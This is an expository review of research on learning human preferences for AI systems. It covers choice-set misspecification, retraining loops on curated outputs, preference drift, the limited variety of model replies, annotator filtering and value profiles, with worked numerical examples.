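Filtering can also happen before a person answers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a robot that watches somebody buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy wrapping and a cheaper, larger pack in dull wrapping. The shopper notices only the first and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper considered both, so it infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

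An assistant can make this mistake when a developer's filter removes the frank reply. Suppose a user with *w* = 0.75 sees only the mixed reply, worth 1, and the reassuring one, worth 0.5. The Luce rule predicts that this user will pick the mixed reply 62% of the time, or about six times in ten questions. After those ten questions, an assistant that accounts for the filter is 73% confident that the user leans towards frankness. An assistant that assumes the frank reply was also on offer is 98% confident that the user leans towards reassurance. With all three replies available, both kinds of user would pick the mixed one equally often, so this assistant treats the six mixed choices as uninformative and each of the four reassuring choices as strong evidence against frankness.

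Freedman, Shah and Dragan sorted such errors into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the person's reward function from the route. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of possible routes.

| Routes the robot assumes were available | Is the best route really available to the person? | Average loss |
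|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every class. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the person picks the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumes the person was choosing from a set that contains only better routes. It therefore infers that the person likes long routes through lava.

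Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero if the person chooses the same option from either set and any two sets are equally likely to occur with their roles swapped. Real blind spots need not be symmetrical in this way. When the researchers simulated a person who considered only routes ending at the goal, the robot lost 0.67.

They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large set of options, but that assumption misled the assistant in the cake example. Their simulated people always chose the best option they had. A user who did that would pick the mixed reply every time, and the assistant would learn nothing from those choices, but it would not be misled. The four reassuring choices were ordinary human errors, which the assistant took as strong evidence because it assumed the wrong set of options. A system that displays its own options can avoid the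 problem by recording which ones the user saw after filtering.

### Retraining on what people pick

Selection has a larger effect when a model trains on the outputs people selected, because each round of picks changes what people can pick next. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop.

Their example is the image generator Midjourney. A user types a prompt such as "butterfly going to the bathroom", gets four images, and asks for a larger version of one. The data set JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns only from images that users picked. This shows that curated data is available for training, but not that anyone has repeated the cycle of curation and retraining many times.

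In the mathematical version, a model produces output *x* with probability *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) in round *t*. It generates *K* outputs independently, a person picks one by the Luce rule, and the next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly. The pick can be in any of the *K* positions, so

$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{r(x_j)-r(x)}}\right]$$

The average is over the other *K* − 1 outputs. An output becomes more common if people pick it more than 1/*K* of the time when it appears.

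Take *K* = 2, and suppose people prefer reassuring replies to frank ones 73% of the time. If a share *s* of the model's replies is reassuring, both options are reassuring with probability *s*², and one of each kind appears with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). The next share is therefore

$$s^2 + 2s(1-s)\times 0.73 = s + 0.46\,s(1-s)$$

The share of reassuring replies starts at 50% and rises to 62%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 93% over five rounds. After ten rounds, only about one reply in 300 is frank, so people seldom see one, even though they still prefer the frank reply 27% of the time.

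Ferbach and colleagues prove this pattern in general. If *r*<sub>\*</sub> is the highest reward the original model can reach, the average of e<sup>*r*</sup> rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

The improvement depends on variation in reward among the model's outputs, and the variance falls to zero in the long run. If the original model gives the best outputs a positive probability, only those remain, in their original proportions to one another. Two styles of reassurance tied for most popular would therefore both remain.

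### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's comparisons, then adjusts a language model to score well on it. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

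where *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new distribution π is from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales.

As *K* grows large, the curation loop multiplies each output's probability by e<sup>*r*</sup> in every round. After *t* rounds the factor is e<sup>*tr*</sup>, which is the RLHF solution with β = 1/*t*. Repeatedly retraining on people's picks is therefore equivalent to RLHF with a penalty that weakens each round, even if nobody has trained a reward model or meant to optimise anything. The change is slower with fewer options. The first round raises the reassuring share from 50% to 62% with two options, 68% with four and 73% with an unlimited number.

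These proofs assume a single, fixed reward function, which matters when people disagree. Suppose 73% of users always pick a reassuring reply if there is one, and 27% always pick a frank one. With two options, the loop runs exactly as before and the minority's replies disappear. With ten options, the minority can nearly always find a frank reply, and the frank share settles at about 25%. So offering more options speeds up the loss of variety if people make noisy choices from shared values, but can prevent that loss if they have firm and different values.

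### Image experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with an image classifier filtering the pictures in place of people. In one experiment the classifier favoured pictures it rated as likely to be aeroplanes, and within ten rounds aeroplanes dominated the output.

A second experiment favoured pictures that the classifier placed in any category with high confidence. This rule did not explicitly favour aeroplanes over cats, or the reverse, but the proportions of the categories became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A similar effect could occur with people if, for instance, they picked well-written replies and the model wrote better in one tone than another.

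The researchers then mixed in *reference data*, which comes from outside the loop. With two real pictures for every curated one, the categories stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

The cake example shows why the amount of reference data matters. In the table, the reference replies are half frank and half reassuring.

| Reference data in each round | Reassuring share after rounds 1 to 5 | Long run |
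|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 72%, 82%, 89%, 93% | 100% |
| 10% | 60%, 69%, 76%, 81%, 84% | 89% |
| 50% | 56%, 59%, 60%, 60%, 61% | 61% |

The reference data restores some frank replies in every round, and the share settles where this balances the effect of people's picks. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e<sup>*r*</sup> stays above its value in the reference data. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from that data if curated outputs make up less than 1/*K* of each round. The half-and-half case with two options just misses this condition but still settles, so the condition is not necessary.

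### Models that train on each other's outputs

With a single model and fixed preferences, more curation improves the model by the curators' standard. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models exchange data. Each model trains on real data, raw outputs and curated outputs, and some of the outputs come from the other model.

They prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if every round contains enough real data. The proof requires each model's training error to have a simple bowl shape with one minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. At the stable point, if λ is the share of curated data in one model's training, a small increase in it changes that model's score *J* by

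$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\; S\,g \big\rangle$$

Here ∇*J* is the direction that improves the score fastest, *g* is the direction in which the curated data alone pushes the model, and the matrix *S* describes how that push changes as it passes back and forth between the models. Even if *g* points towards a better score, *S* can turn the push towards a worse one.

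For example, one model writes captions for pictures and another draws pictures from captions. People pick captions that are more accurate by 1 unit but less detailed by 1 unit. The second model learns from these captions and draws plainer pictures. For every unit of detail the captions have lost, the plainer pictures remove another 0.5 units of detail and 0.8 units of accuracy from the next round's captions. Detail eventually settles 2 units lower. Accuracy ends up 0.6 units lower even though people chose the more accurate captions every time, because their choices add 1 unit and the plainer pictures remove 1.6.

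The paper's own example also involves text and images, and turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 0.5. With the example's numbers, however, one part of any deviation from the stable point it describes grows by 64% and changes sign on each pass through both models, so retraining would never reach that point.

The experiments are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10. A formula for hue made all the picks, favouring warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Raising the curated share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60% improved its score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered its score in a setting where more did. The reversal is unsurprising, because some of the curated pictures then reflected the opposite taste, but a developer who collected pictures from the web might not know whose taste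 had selected them. When both models trained heavily on each other's output, neither satisfied its own users, and more curation hardly helped.

They also trained two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, entirely on each other's data. Each improved on the kind of text the other normally handled but hardly changed on its own task. Curation can therefore improve results on the kind of data people see but have little effect on the task the model is used for.

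### Preferences that follow the outputs

People may also come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the loop. They describe users' preferences by a list of numbers, *w*, that moves towards the average features of the model's outputs in each round:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

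Here β is the speed of the drift (not the RLHF penalty), and φ̄ is the average.

In the paper's model with two options and a choice sharpness of 2, suppose the assistant starts with 90% reassuring replies, but users choose the frank one 73% of the time when they see both. If their preferences never change, the reassuring share falls to 30% after seven rounds and eventually to zero. If their preferences instead move a tenth of the way towards the current outputs in each round, the share falls only to 70% in seven rounds. By then users have seen so many reassuring replies that they slightly prefer them, and the share starts to rise again. Reassuring replies eventually dominate, and users approve of them. This happens without any planning, unlike in the earlier cases where a system had an incentive to change people's values.

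Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any single output can be a stable end point, where the model produces only that output and users prefer it. They call this "winner lock-in". However, their proof that a particular output takes over applies only when that output already dominates. For categories with nothing in common, its share must start above 87.5%, and users' preferences must already be close to it.

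With enough reference data, the model and the users reach the same end point wherever they start. In the cake example, when half the data is reference data, split evenly between the two kinds of reply, the model returns to giving 50% of each. But the users, who began by favouring frankness, end up with no preference. Reference data therefore prevents lock-in partly by determining what people come to like, so whoever chooses it has a good deal of influence.

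In the CIFAR-10 experiments, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the aeroplane share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats did the same for cats. When 90% of the pictures in each round were real, the categories stayed close to equal in both cases. We can't learn much about drifting preferences from these results, because the drift was set at 1% per round in the main experiments and fixed preferences caused a similar collapse in the earlier aeroplane experiment. Changing the drift rate mainly changed how fast preferences moved. The drift rule is also an assumption. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift people's opinions, but nobody measured β on real users.

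### How much reference data is enough

The three papers agree that reference data stabilises retraining, but their guarantees cover very different amounts of curated data.

| Paper | What it guarantees | Curated share the guarantee allows | Curated share in the image experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues | The model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data | Less than 1/*K*, so under 25% with four options | 33% |
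| Zhang and colleagues | Two models settle at one stable point | Depends on the models | 50% to 60% |
| Wei and colleagues | Model and users settle at one end point | About one part in ten billion at the experiments' settings | 10% to 67% |

The last guarantee is so strict because its formula uses worst-case bounds at every step and grows exponentially with how sharply users choose. Even for users who choose almost at random, the guarantee applies only when at most a sixth of the data is curated. The experiments are therefore evidence that reference data still works far outside the conditions covered by proofs, but they can't show where it stops working.

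Designers can also choose the reference data deliberately. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and made pictures of these categories expensive to collect. When half of each round's data was reference data drawn evenly from all ten categories, all four fell below 8%. Raising that share to 80% kept them above it, at a cost of 65,600 units per round. A reference set weighted by their algorithm met the target with 33% reference data and cost 44,043 units. But somebody had to decide beforehand which categories to protect, and that is harder to decide for values than for types of image.

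### When selection improves a model

Models trained on their own unselected outputs can get worse from one generation to the next, a problem called *model collapse*. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting which outputs to train on prevents this.

In their theory, a generator labels examples and gets a share *p* of the labels wrong. A verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which means that *p* must be below

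$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the selected labels becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above. The verifier doesn't have to be very good. If it keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the threshold is 75%, so labels from a generator that is wrong 70% of the time can still train a perfect classifier.

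To test the idea, researchers trained a neural network to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first choice of answer was accurate to within 1% just 20% of the time, but the best of 50 candidates was that accurate 60% of the time. The network often produced a good answer that it didn't rank first. A new network trained on ten million unchecked answers was worse than the original, while training on perfectly checked answers nearly doubled accuracy.

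In a second test, a Llama-2 language model wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept the one-eighth that best matched summaries by professionals. A model trained on these beat one trained on all the professional summaries. Letting Llama-2 select from its own summaries also helped. Selection by Llama-3 was hardly better than random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself, so being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at judging another model's attempts.

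These results don't conflict mathematically with the curation loop. In both, selection increases whatever the selector favours and removes the rest. This is clearly good for eigenvalues, where the rest consists of errors, but when people want different things, selection removes answers that some of them prefer.

The same formula applies to the cake example. Suppose a generator labels frankness as the better choice half the time and reassurance the other half, and people keep 73% of the labels for reassurance and 27% of those for frankness. Half the generator's labels are wrong for each group of users, which is below the 73% threshold for users who want reassurance but above the 27% threshold for users who want frankness. A classifier trained on the kept labels is therefore always right about the first group and always wrong about the second.

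## Evidence from deployed systems and collected preference data

In the retraining experiments, formulas and classifiers usually selected the data. Real preference data has often been filtered in two other ways before any model trains on it. A language model wrote the options, and the data set's builders decided whose answers to keep.

### Do the replies differ enough?

Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Meta, give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which measures how often models leave out one side of such a difference.

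The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked the best of four replies. The researchers prepared three of the replies to represent the two ends and the middle of a range of values. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The main analysis uses two ranges from research on the World Values Survey: traditional to secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its place in the range, and a participant's score was the average.

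In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle but spread into all four combinations of values. Twenty-one language models also answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o scored their answers. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two scales.

The difference between the averages is convincing, but the 41% is harder to interpret. If the prompts were split evenly, each participant answered only about seven questions on each range. A participant who picked randomly among the three prepared replies would typically score about 0.15 from the middle, so some of the spread among people is chance. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary reply, so it can't show how many people were content with what models normally write.

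How often a set of options includes both sides matters more for preference learning. Developers usually show people at most four replies. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%, on average across the models. Making word choice more random did not reliably raise these rates. If every reply were equally likely to express traditional values, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4% per reply, and a developer would need about 74 replies to be 95% sure of getting one. Active selection can't supply a traditional reply when none of the existing replies is traditional.

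### Several models, similar replies

Using several models may not add much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often write much the same thing. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 replies to each from every model. Software converted the replies into lists of numbers and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 for identical texts. Among the 25 models they describe in most detail, replies from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

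Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are less striking than they look. The original study compared them with replies to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1 but share no topic or format. Two replies that express different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

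Neither study measured how varied human answers would be. When 15 more recent models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies used a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that model outputs can also be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the task.

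People can also disagree about options that look alike. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of replies, and they often disagreed about which was better. Ordinary model-written replies may therefore reveal some differences in taste, although with one answer per person we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Reward models' scores matched average human ratings less closely where people disagreed. Part of that drop is probably automatic, because the average ratings of contested replies tend to be close together, which leaves less variation to predict.

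### Asking for dissimilar replies

Zhang, Milli and colleagues widened the options by telling one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single answer, so that each reply could differ from the ones before it. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%, although they had not asked for either kind specifically.

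The researchers then tested whether more varied options made values easier to learn. They trained two Llama models on replies that a GPT-4o judge had picked as best expressing a given value. When the replies were generated independently, even by 21 different models, a fine-tuned model expressed the value better than its original version only about half the time, no better than chance. When a single model generated deliberately dissimilar replies, the fine-tuned model won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge also graded the results, so this was a test with a simulated user. It is good evidence that a model can't learn a value from options that hardly vary in it, but not that the method captures what people want.

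Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At the start of each conversation, people chose among three deliberately dissimilar replies and an ordinary one from Llama. OpenAI used a very similar mix in a study of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked three replies written to cover different realistic opinions, plus one from GPT-4o, then explained their choices and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI presents the data set, CoVal, as a tool for understanding disagreement, not as a description of single correct answers.

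Both accounts concern research data and don't establish how either company picks replies for the comparisons that train its products. The range of opinions offered still depends on the developer or its model. Even with Meta's instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional reply.

Suppose 1,000 bereaved users each choose among four secular replies. Their choices could be the same whether none of them wanted a religious reply or 400 did. If one of the four replies had been religious and nobody had picked it, that would be evidence that few of them wanted a religious reply, at least one worded that way.

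### A taste for familiar text

Even when the options vary, people may favour the most conventional one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *typicality bias*. It draws on psychological research in which people tended to like things they had encountered often and to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

To look for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then used a *base model*, which is trained to predict text but not on preferences, to measure how probable each reply was. The more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When a reply's probability relative to its rival went from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above, its chance of getting the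 higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, or roughly from 41% to 59%.

Equally correct replies may still differ in clarity or completeness. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more predictable and more helpful, so the result doesn't separate a bias towards the familiar from good judgement. The same problem affects a second check, in which base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability about 52% to 62% of the time across four preference data sets. GPT-4 had supplied the labels in one of these data sets, so that part of the evidence isn't about human taste.

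The paper also works out what such a bias would do in training. Suppose the learned reward of a reply *y* is its true value plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. If β is the strength of the usual RLHF penalty, the trained model then writes *y* with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model has only two possible replies about the cake, one frank and one reassuring. It gives the reassuring one 70% of the time, and people value the two equally. Without the bias, training would leave the 70% unchanged. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the reassuring share rises to 84%. If β is a tenth of α, frank replies almost disappear. When people value replies equally, the bias favours whichever was already more common, and repeated retraining on people's choices would strengthen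 the effect.

The HelpSteer estimate of α, about 0.6, doesn't apply directly to this formula because it is based on the average log probability per *token* (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. If all replies are 100 tokens long, the right α is a hundredth of the measured one. With β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 7, so the effect is much weaker. The bias could still make models' replies more alike, but this estimate doesn't show that it explains much of the sameness.

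The proposed remedy is to ask a model for several replies at once, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one reply at a time. For poems, the variety score rose from 11.4 to 21.9 with almost no change in quality. But asking for a list without probabilities already raised the score to 18.3, so the probabilities accounted for only about a third of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the replies together, which Meta's instruction also requires.

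Factors other than familiarity and content may also affect a vote. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site where the French government collects votes between chatbots' replies. Its developers warn that writing style and response speed may influence the votes. They note that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference, and some users may like the style.

### Removing disagreement

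Data set builders often remove inconsistent answers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students to label its data and discarded 15% of the samples because the labellers couldn't agree. That makes sense for a test that needs correct answers, but it also removes the cases where a system would most need to ask the individual user.

*HPSv3* (2025) describes a stricter process for comparing images. To join, annotators had to match professional artists' reference judgments on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and for this part of the data the researchers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. If the 20 test pairs are independent, a person who matches the reference 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, while a person who matches it 70% of the time has a 24% chance. The test can't show whether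 the second person is careless or has different taste.

Filters for spam annotators have a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common types on fairly subjective tasks and found that they could remove people with minority opinions instead of spammers. Most spammers gave a spread of answers similar to that of good annotators, and those who could be reliably identified tended to follow a fixed pattern. The filters worked best when they removed only a small share of people.

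Some developers change the labels instead of deleting them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reversed preferences that conflicted with its reward models. People who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals, so most of the reversed labels were probably errors or unusual opinions. But the checkers could report only their own preferences, not what the original person had wanted.

Much of the disagreement in preference data comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments of chatbot replies after three days, and they preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. People who make their usual choice 80% of the time would match their earlier answers at this rate. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. This reduces noise but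 also excludes mild preferences that are real.

### Who does the labelling

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much preference labels depend on who supplies them. In the MultiPref data set, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of replies. Jha selected the 2,885 pairs on which both members of each group agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners in 9.2%.

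A ranking of six language models was nevertheless the same with either group's labels, because most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. With more models, the gaps between neighbours would be smaller, and Jha calculates that a ranking of ten would have an 86% chance of changing. A reward model learns from individual labels, so an unchanged ranking is little evidence that its training data is reliable. Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the choice between crowd workers and experts, since the three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers more often, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

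However, chance could account for much of the 9.2%. If all four people share the same preference and each independently picks the better reply 80% of the time, as the repeated judgments above suggest, the two groups would still contradict each other in 11% of the cases where both are unanimous. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts and crowd workers have different values. Repeated answers from the same people would help to show whether they do, but some data sets don't allow even Jha's comparison. HelpSteer2, which Jha also hoped to use, has only combined scores and no annotator identities. In PRISM, no two people judged the same replies.

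### Describing each person's values

If a dataset records who gave each answer, a system can learn about individuals instead of merging everyone's answers into one label. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used this *value profile* to predict the person's other ratings. They compared these predictions with ones the second model made with no personal information, with demographic details, and with the original ratings.

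Let *L* be the average prediction error, measured by how little probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The share of useful information that a profile keeps is

$$\frac{L_{\text{no information}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{no information}} - L_{\text{original ratings}}}$$

This share was over 70% on all four of the larger data sets, which had between 37,000 and 731,000 ratings. It measures how much of the information in the original ratings the profiles keep, not how many answers they predict correctly. For example, if the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the original ratings and 0.93 with the profile, the profile keeps 70% of the information, even though the original ratings reduce the error by only 0.10.

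The four data sets cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. In the moral judgments set, the "raters" are written values, not people. The study also included choices between chatbot replies, the kind of data closest to the comparisons in preference learning. That set had only about 8,000 ratings, and the researchers left it out of the 70% figure because the results were too noisy.

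Demographic details helped predict ratings much less than profiles did, except for political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. The researchers also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. For toxic language and political opinions, eight groups predicted ratings about as well as a separate profile for each person, which suggests that people disagreed in a few common ways. A system could learn a lot about a new user by identifying their group. In the other two data sets, groups captured less of the variation.

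In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), a University of Washington dissertation that includes this work, Sorensen also found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at adapting to different people's judgments and narrows their answers to questions with many valid replies. The training that makes a model useful as an assistant can therefore make it a poorer source of options.

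A person can read and correct their own value profile, unlike the weights of a neural network. This could matter where the data has gaps. For example, a profile based only on choices among secular replies contains no evidence about whether the person would have wanted a religious one, but the person could add that preference themselves.
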